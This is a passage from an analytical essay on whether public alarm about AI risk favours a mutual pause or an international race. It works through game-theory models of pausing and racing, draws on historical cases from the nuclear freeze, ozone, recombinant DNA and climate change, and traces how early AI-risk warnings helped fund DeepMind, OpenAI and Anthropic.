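| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better once C exceeds about 1.96, but if the rival races, C must exceed about 21.7. The thresholds are so far apart because pausing alongside the rival cuts the chance of catastrophe from 13.5% to zero, while pausing alone cuts it only from 15% to 13.5% and gives up most of the chance of winning.

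C is easier to understand as a tolerance for risk. If a government that is certain to lose the race could instead take a gamble in which it either wins or suffers a catastrophe, the largest chance of catastrophe it would accept is 1 / (1 + C). That chance is 34% for a government at the joint-pause threshold and 4.4% for one at the lone-pause threshold.

The same payoffs also show how sure a government must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too.

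| C | Chance of catastrophe it would accept rather than lose for certain | How sure it must be that the rival will pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Races regardless |
| 2 | 33% | 98% |
| 3 | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 17% | 38% |
| 9 | 10% | 17% |
| 25 | 4% | Pauses regardless |

So fear matters more in the trust game than the two thresholds suggest. It doesn't create trust, but as it grows, a government needs steadily less trust in its rival to pause. Even a government willing to run a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat will pause if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that its rival will.

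But the outcome also depends on how likely each government thinks the other is to pause. With the danger fixed at C = 5, two governments will both race if each puts that chance at 30% and both pause if each puts it at 50%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by economists and mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, reaches a harsher version of this result. In its model, two countries develop AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Both bear the full expected harm from a catastrophe as soon as either one speeds up. Suppose being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and a careful country whose rival speeds up would be first with probability x. A joint slowdown is then stable if the expected harm exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If x is 0.1 and A − B is 1, the harm has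 to exceed 0.4. But once one country speeds up, the other can't reduce the risk by going slowly, so no amount of fear leads a country to pause alone. Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding a build-up of existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

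The two thresholds in the worked example depend heavily on how likely a racing winner is to lose control. They would be about 7.9 and 75 if that chance were 5% instead of 15%, and 0.5 and 8.3 if it were 30%. A government's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is therefore matters as much as how bad it thinks one would be, and people who issue warnings are usually trying to change both.

Roussel and colleagues get their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues and an older one with a 31% estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are lower, at around 5%. None of these surveys measured how much more dangerous a race is than a pause, which is the figure the model requires. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. Its 272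 experts gave a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures. The similarity to 15% means very little, because the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe.

The assumption that a pause removes all risk also favors pausing. The results depend on how a pause is defined, too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, defines a joint pause as one in which nobody builds superintelligence. A country then keeps to the pause if the chance of doom exceeds W / (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a country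 can't lose to a rival that has stopped. It does matter in Roussel's model, where two pausing countries still compete, but carefully.

Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, two of the Roussel paper's seven authors, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Members of the institute also commented on drafts, though a Flemish public research fund paid for the work. The institute's involvement is a reason for caution about the model's inputs and about the paper's claim that the world is moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, but it doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check.

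### When only one country is afraid

Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same C, and Abraham and colleagues give both the same view of the risks. Both groups leave differing views to later work. For public awareness this is the most important omission, because people in different countries hear different warnings and have different ways of pressuring their governments. But the worked example can be extended by giving each country its own C and assuming each knows the other's.

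Suppose one country is at C = 9 and the other at C = 1. The unafraid country races whatever happens. The frightened country won't pause alone until its C passes 21.7, so it races too, just as it would have before growing awareness raised its C from 1 to 9.

If the frightened government's fear rises further, to C = 25, it pauses alone. The unafraid rival then wins nine times out of ten, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 13.5%. Opponents of campaigning in the West have worried about this outcome. The model partly supports their concern, but in it a government pauses alone only if its fear is extreme, and keeps racing if its fear is moderate.

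The outcome is very different if the second country is even modestly worried. With one country at C = 25 and the other at C = 5, the first pauses regardless and the second would rather join it than break away, so both pause. A joint pause requires both countries to be above the joint-pause threshold, but beyond that, a great deal of fear in one can make up for less in the other. A campaigner who could raise C by three points in one country would therefore do best to choose the less frightened one, provided that the increase took it past the threshold. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which safety swayed Americans but had no clear effect on Chinese respondents, suggests that public opinion, at least, differs between the two countries, though the officials who set policy may not share their citizens' views.

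When one side has a lead, restraint is harder to start, but at high levels of fear it is easier to secure than between equals. Suppose the leader would win three races in four if both sides made the same choice. The laggard then joins a pause only above C = 3.4, compared with 1.96 for evenly matched rivals. But the leader will pause alone above C = 10.3, and a laggard whose C is above 3.4 will then follow. If the leader would instead win nine races in ten, the leader pauses and the laggard races when C is between 3.5 and 4.3.

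All this assumes that governments can tell how afraid their rivals are, which is optimistic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that inspectors can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared view of the danger won't be enough unless countries can also verify what the other is doing. Public alarm might help a little, because a government can more plausibly say it wants to stop when its voters, scientists and journalists are all visibly worried. A rival that only needed reassurance might believe it, but one below the joint-pause threshold would carry on regardless.

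### Does a frightened public raise C?

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is growing, making a moratorium more feasible. They cite expert statements and polls from 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the international declaration at Bletchley Park, and the government AI safety institutes that followed.

This record shows that governments have taken an interest, but it is weaker evidence that any of them would accept a pause. A government can order companies to share their safety tests, or set up an institute to study the models, without slowing development. The polling dates from 2023, and concern about extinction fell over the following year and a half. By 2026 the US administration wanted to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race (quoted in Rendall and colleagues), so if C had risen in Washington since 2023,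 another factor had risen faster.

Warnings about AI may also raise the perceived value of winning the race, because anyone who explains why superintelligence could end humanity also explains why it could decide who runs the world. C is the badness of catastrophe divided by the value of winning rather than losing. Suppose a warning doubles a leader's fear of losing control but triples the value the leader puts on winning. C falls from 3 to 2, and the leader, though more afraid, now has to be 98% sure that the rival will pause before holding back, up from 67%.

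Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of a decisive advantage risks starting an intense arms race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders may have a personal motive as well. One commenter on the August 2026 post pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The poster replied that government officials don't think about this. The commenter expected them to start at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

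Expecting AGI soon can also work against restraint. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. As long as the prize outweighs the fear, countries find it easier to cooperate if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from careful development then count for more. A warning that AGI is two years away makes the danger vivid, but it also shortens the period in which cooperation could benefit countries. Roussel and colleagues similarly conclude that certainty about superintelligence encourages racing. Their equations support a slightly different claim, that a pause is easier when speed is a less reliable way to win. If a racer beat a pauser only 68% of the time in the worked example, the thresholds would drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

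People may also respond more to their place in the race than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human players in a simple race between safe and unsafe development and varied the size of the risk across three versions. Falling behind drove unsafe choices. Each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if a mistake could kill everybody. But the finding fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that news about a rival's progress is dangerous in itself.

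One way to raise C is to make winning look less valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner may not get a decisive advantage, so that racing is in nobody's interest. If W is 0.5 in the worked example instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.5 and 10.3, a larger effect than doubling everyone's fear. (Leonard Dung is also an author of the Roussel paper and the Rendall paper, so the three are not independent.) This argument is awkward for a movement that wants people to grasp how powerful superintelligence would be, and no bestselling book has made it.

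### Voters and customers who punish racing

In these models the public can influence a government only by changing what it believes about the danger, but real publics can also punish governments. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that countries aren't single rational actors, and that parties trying to win the next election may do things that make no sense for the country in the long run. They treat this as a complication, but it may be the main way public opinion matters.

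Suppose voters punish a government for racing, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. In the worked example, the lone-pause threshold then falls from 21.7 to 15. A penalty of 0.3 lowers it to 1.7. The effect is so large because voters punish a racing government whether or not its rival races, while pausing against a racing rival prevents hardly any catastrophes. Officials don't need to share the public's fears for this to work, as long as they want to avoid the penalty.

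The drawback is that a penalty in one country can make that country pause alone, which moderate fear doesn't do. If only one of the two governments answers to voters, and the other has a C below 1.96, public anger makes the accountable government drop out of the race and the other wins.

Customers can punish companies in the same way. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers who can save money by making unsafe products and users who decide whether to adopt them, with no government involved. Users may always adopt, never adopt, follow free media whose recommendations are no better than chance, or pay for reliable media that are right 90% of the time. Strategies spread if they earn more than average and die out otherwise.

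In this model, good reporting can keep developers making safe products if safety and accurate information both cost little. If a developer earns 0.4 from each adopted product, safe development breaks down once its extra cost passes about 0.25. Even when both costs are low, safe development can rise and fall in cycles. Once accurate media have driven out unsafe products, users stop following the reports and adopt everything, and unsafe developers return to exploit them until vigilance becomes worthwhile again. The outcome also depends on starting conditions. In one case, a population with half of its developers safe went through these cycles indefinitely, while one that started at 45% collapsed until every developer was unsafe and nobody used the products. About 39% of the starting points tested ended in that collapse.

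This is encouraging about faulty medical chatbots and says much less about extinction. In the model a careful user avoids an unsafe product and comes to no harm, but nobody escapes a loss of control by choosing a different chatbot. The cost of safety is also likely to be far above the model's limit if safety means giving up the lead in a race for superintelligence. (A small grant from the Future of Life Institute supported a workshop connected with this research.)

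*Trust or Check?* (2026) gives users more ways to monitor developers over repeated dealings, but it treats regulators as background conditions that don't respond to anyone. Campaigners hope that frightened voters will push regulators to restrain companies in a race. A model of that process would need to include voters, regulators and companies together. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticize existing models for leaving out the social setting of AI development, and they list the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives among the open questions.

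## What happened after earlier public alarms about technology?

Race models leave out how voters, companies and regulators react to one another over the years, so it helps to look at earlier technologies that frightened the public. Alarm about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (DNA that combines pieces from different organisms) led to limits that nearly everyone followed. The nuclear freeze campaign did not achieve a freeze, though other forms of arms control followed, and climate agreements are still slow and partial. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and historians disagree about how much the public contributed to each outcome.

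### Why public interest might not last

Campaigners often worry that the public will lose interest before anything changes. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American interest in domestic problems usually goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

1. A serious problem exists, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly.
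3. People slowly realise that a solution would be expensive and would take away something many of them enjoy.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, others get bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. Interest returns only now and then, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up during the alarm usually survive.

Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and aren't exciting to watch. AI risk meets the second condition because the companies creating the risk also sell something useful.

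Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the more hopeful fifth stage by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In the five policy areas where they could make the comparison, this activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Some of the difference has nothing to do with public attention, because the comparison for defence is between the 1930s and the Cold War. But polls on the environment point the same way. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a Resources for the Future review of a decade of surveys, found that pollution had largely dropped off people's lists of the country's biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had held up.

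### The nuclear freeze

In September 1981, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30% rated the chances as good or certain, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* Peace groups were already asking the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons when Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1979 that they ask both superpowers to stop at the same time, and to end testing and deployment as well as production. In terms of the race models, this was a demand for a joint pause, and people could understand it without knowing anything about missiles.

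Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how large the campaign became. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That year voters in ten states decided on a freeze, and nine of the states backed it. Together with local ballots, these referendums covered about a third of the US electorate. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favour and 20% against. (The San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.)

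*The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* recounts that President Reagan's staff saw the nuclear freeze campaign as a threat and set up an interdepartmental group to regain control of the debate. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was directing it. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in favor of a milder one backed by Reagan, by 204 votes to 202. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but the Senate set a similar one aside that October by 58 to 40. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states in that year's election.

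Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the nuclear freeze campaign with a more concrete victory, Congress's decision in December 1982 to withhold money for building the MX missile. They call it the first such defeat for a modern president. The decision only delayed the missile, and the air force eventually deployed 50.

Historians still argue about whether the campaign pushed Reagan towards arms control. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish nuclear weapons. But George Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, and the historian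 John Lewis Gaddis has made a similar argument. Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Mikhail Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied having been overawed by American military power. Other historians, including Paul Lettow, believe that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along.

The timing supports Wittner on Reagan's change of tone, and Reagan's remark in 1983 shows that he was thinking about the politics of the issue. The timing fits the treaties less well. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles came in December 1987, four years after the press had lost interest in the freeze. Wittner argues that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev too, and Gorbachev said as much, but he was also a reformer whose economy could hardly afford an arms race. Wittner goes too far in claiming that the freeze campaign secured its objectives. The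 campaign probably made Reagan readier to negotiate, but the treaties had to wait for a Soviet leader who also wanted them.

An AI pause would also need a willing partner, and it would be harder to negotiate than Forsberg's freeze for two reasons. The freeze would have preserved rough parity between the superpowers, while a halt to frontier AI would lock in the leader's advantage. Each side could also count most of the other's missiles by satellite, but satellites can't measure AI capabilities.

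### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They held a press conference, linked the danger to skin cancer, and called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant, which people could replace with alternatives without understanding the chemistry.

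Manufacturers fought back. One trade publication suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. But in 1975 the company behind Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. Almost every American company had switched before the government banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. European producers carried on. DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*.

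After that the public lost interest. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending the limits to other uses, but the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, the Reagan administration was unsympathetic, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The cause was still uncertain, but the word "hole" and NASA's pictures drew more attention than forecasts of gradual decline had.

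DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits in September 1986. Its scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. DuPont also stood to profit from limits. Falling demand for aerosols had left the industry with too many factories, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, hadn't risen for over a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. American officials also had to assure DuPont that a treaty wouldn't give its European competitors an advantage.

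In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by around the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, points out that DuPont's chairman was still defending its position in a letter to senators on 4 March 1988. Later that month, after new measurements showed ozone loss over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed on a full phase-out and a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. By 2017 they had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controlled.

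Diplomats credited a new environmental consciousness, while DuPont credited the science. Falkner (2005) objects to accounts that credit only states, because companies' decisions about technology also shaped the rules. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and profit were all necessary. This seems right, though they relied partly on DuPont officials, who had reason to describe the company's change of position as orderly. Their evidence also suggests that the public contributed in a less obvious way, because the boycotts of the 1970s made CFCs less profitable and left DuPont with less to lose by giving them up ten years later.

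The heads of AI companies who now ask for regulation could similarly be both sincere and self-interested. A company that holds back while its rivals don't has a good reason to want rules for everyone. But DuPont had a substitute to sell, and CFCs were a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator. No AI company has a substitute that gives customers the benefits of a more capable model and is known to be safe.

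### Recombinant DNA

Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and voted to resume work with safeguards. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is an account by the man who ran the NIH for most of the controversy.

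The activist group Science for the People had sent the meeting a letter insisting on public participation, but the scientists never formally discussed it. They went home thinking they had calmed people down. Instead, newspapers that had barely covered the subject were suddenly full of scare headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday*. According to *Germ-Line Gene Editing*, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

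In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard and called public hearings, where he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", presumably meaning their acronyms (filmed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it. The council also referred the question to a board of residents that included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk from a typewriter ribbon company. The board met twice a week for four months, and in December it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977, after voting down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban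 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

People with no experience of biological research had therefore reached a conclusion close to the experts'. The NIH rules covered only government-funded research, but the Cambridge ordinance also covered private laboratories. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws.

In Washington the scientists mostly got their way. Kennedy's bill would have created a commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. By then, new findings had convinced several of the people who first raised the alarm that the work was safe, and Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes their intensive effort to block the strictest provisions. Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules such as those in Cambridge, and withdrew its support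 from one bill when an amendment weakened the override (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*). No such law passed, and the NIH relaxed its own rules at the end of 1978. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that research organisations in West Germany also defeated a proposed law in 1980.

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves and earn the public's trust by doing so, a story that Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) calls "near-mythic". *Asilomar Goes Underground* gives more weight to Cambridge, which turned laboratory hazards from a question of national research policy into one of local public health. People who were at the hearings judge the results differently. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), the biologist Jonathan King, who testified about the dangers, says he would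 have liked stronger rules but considers these a step forward. David Clem, then a councillor and later a property developer, says that biotechnology companies came to Cambridge "because the rules were established". He probably gives the rules too much credit, since Harvard and MIT were already there, but the rules evidently didn't keep companies away.

Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day (2026) that residents took the voluntary pause as an admission of danger. An AI executive who calls for a slowdown may frighten people in the same way. But in the 1970s the fear passed as scientists learned more and nobody fell ill, whereas many AI researchers have become more worried as the models improve. The biologists also had little money at stake at first and depended heavily on one funder, the NIH, whose conditions they had to accept. Frontier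 AI companies already have investors and customers, and they have no equivalent of the NIH.

### Climate change

Nearly everybody has heard of climate change. It has been in the news since at least 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun. People's understanding was patchy, and in the early 1990s many Americans confused it with the ozone hole. Campaigners' demands ranged from carbon taxes to an end to coal.

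The incentives were much worse for climate change than for ozone. Cutting emissions first threatens coal and oil companies, then raises costs for anyone who drives or heats a home. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would lack ozone's favourable politics because the costs would be concentrated and the benefits spread widely. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which countries agreed that December, bound only the richer ones, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers almost every country, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. President Trump has taken the United States out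 of it twice.

Americans also divided by party over global warming. In the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup nearly the same answers about whether its effects had begun, but by 2008 they were more than 30 points apart. Public awareness was already widespread before the issue became partisan, so AI's smaller party gap could also widen.

One explanation for the split is organised efforts to spread doubt. Andersen and colleagues, who worked on the Montreal Protocol, say that a few of the same people attacked the science on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate. They think the attacks failed on ozone because trusted scientists explained their findings to officials. Climate scientists did the same with less success. A more likely reason is that DuPont eventually stood to gain from the ozone treaty, while most oil companies never had a comparable reason to change sides. Limits on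 fossil fuels also meant taxes and regulation on a scale that conservatives would have disliked whatever the science showed.

Progress on climate change has been fastest where clean technology became cheap. German subsidies, which owed a good deal to the country's green movement, created a market for solar panels in the 2000s and helped Chinese factories bring the price down. Public concern in Germany thus made it cheaper for countries with less worried voters to cut emissions. Investment in AI safety could work similarly if it produced methods that rivals wanted to copy, although a company that used them only to build more powerful models would be no safer.

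### What separated success from failure

Public attention faded or fluctuated in all four cases, but Downs's explanation fits only climate change well. Many people lost enthusiasm for climate policy when they saw what it would cost them, although interest kept coming back. The nuclear freeze would have cost ordinary voters nothing, and its supporters drifted away after Reagan softened his tone and won re-election. The ozone problem looked solved once CFCs were gone from American spray cans. People had good reason to become less afraid of recombinant DNA.

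The durable limits depended more on whether people had a cheap way to comply and whether somebody could punish those who didn't.

| Case | Cheap way to comply? | What a defector might gain | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, first for sprays and then for refrigerants | Market share | Treaty members, by restricting trade |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, secure laboratories and weakened bacteria | A head start on discoveries | The NIH, by withholding grants |
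| Nuclear freeze | Yes, stopping saves money | A military edge | Only the other superpower, by resuming the race |
| Climate change | Only recently, and only for some uses | Cheaper energy and exports | Nobody, under Kyoto or Paris |
| Frontier AI | None known | Possibly a decisive lead | Nobody yet |

On these questions AI looks worse than climate change. A country that cuts its emissions alone reduces warming in proportion, while in the worked example of an AI race a lone pause barely lowered the risk. AI's main advantage is that only a few companies make the product, as with CFCs. It is easier to negotiate with half a dozen producers than with every driver and power station operator on earth, and governments that control the supply of advanced chips might be able to use that control the way countries used trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

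The public didn't create most of the favourable conditions. The NIH had its rules before Cambridge held a hearing, and chemists had identified possible CFC substitutes by the late 1970s. When the public did make a difference, it changed what a company could earn, as American shoppers did, or whom a rule covered, as the Cambridge board did. Neither group needed nearly as many people as turned out for the freeze.

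## Has attention to AI risk drawn money and people into safety or into the race?

Attention to AI risk has drawn people and money into both safety and the race to build more capable AI. Several people who read about superintelligence founded companies to build it, and others who were worried about it funded them, whereas nobody who read about the ozone hole founded a company to make CFCs. Safety work started so far behind that it is still tiny compared with the spending on more capable AI.

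### How a true warning can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways that spreading true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no details, since a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already in print. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and little idea which would work best, so if everyone working on defence talks about viruses, they narrow that person's search. Trying to keep an idea quiet can also backfire, because a clumsy attempt to suppress it suggests that it is valuable.

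Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious such harms are. Writing three years before he published *Superintelligence*, he allows that studying existential risk could itself do more harm than good, although "one likes to believe" that on balance it helps.

Most of the people whom warnings drew into AI thought they were preventing a disaster, not seeking a weapon, so they don't fit Bostrom's adversary well. Confident readers can accept everything in a warning about superintelligence and conclude that they should build superintelligence first. Physicists did something similar in 1939, when Leo Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme.

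### What the founders said at the time

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg was already worried about AI, and in an interview the following year he called it the "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis had wanted to build general AI for years for its own sake. Fear of AI therefore explains only part of why DeepMind began, but it explains more about who funded it. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, who was then funding Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. Thiel's firm invested within months. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder alarmed by Yudkowsky's writing, also invested, as did Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that he did so to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a return.

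Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which made some of the same people more afraid. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed, and OpenAI opened in December.

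These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence than speeches because the writers didn't expect the public to read them. But lawyers chose which ones to file, and Altman was courting a donor known to fear AI, so he had a reason to emphasize the danger whatever else he wanted.

The later emails also show that "concern about AI risk" among OpenAI's founders included both a fear of losing control of AI and a fear that a rival would win. In 2016 Musk, worried that DeepMind would win, wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the control he was demanding could create one. The fear of a rival's victory raises the winner's advantage in the race models, and it is the one that leads people to start a competitor.

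Philanthropists who wanted to reduce AI risk also helped fund OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders joined OpenAI's board.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who also gave money to AI safety, supplied about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised a year later. Investors who said they took catastrophic AI risk seriously therefore provided most of the company's first $700 million. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that the founders all believed that models would keep improving as developers added computing power, and that somebody needed to work on safety as well.

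Zarkesh (2026), who joined Anthropic in 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team there, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company's purpose shifted over time. In this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh doesn't think this took any bad faith. Employees who believe their company is likelier than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and the same reason makes each compromise on safety easier to justify.

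Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted in Transformer, compared the result to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were "super concerned about climate change". Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman was probably needling a critic, but the introduction to Thiel did happen.

Hardly any of this involved the public. DeepMind found its first big investor through a circle of a few hundred enthusiasts, when most voters had never heard of AI risk, and OpenAI began as an email between two rich men. The safety field avoided public attention throughout, but if warnings did start a race, the danger came from warning people with the money and skill to enter it, rather than the public.

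### Would the race have happened anyway?

Something like the current AI race would almost certainly have happened without public attention to AI risk. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and within months Google had outbid Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu for their start-up. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, grew out of a hedge fund. None of these companies needed warnings about AI risk to see that AI might be valuable.

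It is harder to say when the race would have happened without OpenAI. Google had an impressive chatbot in 2021 and kept it from the public, then rushed out a rival after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had also bet earlier than others on much larger language models. Its GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, and Huawei and the Korean company Naver announced models of similar size about a year later. But both companies had GPT-3 to copy, and Bostrom points out that demonstrating something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it. Without OpenAI, models of that size might have arrived a good deal more than a year later.

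Safety research also contributed to the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Several of them saw this as a step towards AI that does what people want. Five years later OpenAI used the method to turn a rambling language model into a chatbot that tens of millions of people enjoyed using.

Better evidence could separate the two explanations. Investors' private notes from 2010 to 2015 would show whether ordinary venture capitalists were turning down the same founders. If they were, the investors who feared AI did make the difference. It would also help to know what OpenAI's first researchers would have done without OpenAI. Sutskever was already at Google, and might have built similar models there with more computers. If companies with no ties to the AI safety community were already working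 towards a model like GPT-3 before they heard of it, their internal plans would give a fairer estimate of the lead than their release dates do.

Based on public information, the warnings probably brought the AI race forward by one to several years and put unusually worried people at leading AI companies. Whether the overall result was bad depends on how much those people's worry has changed what their companies do.

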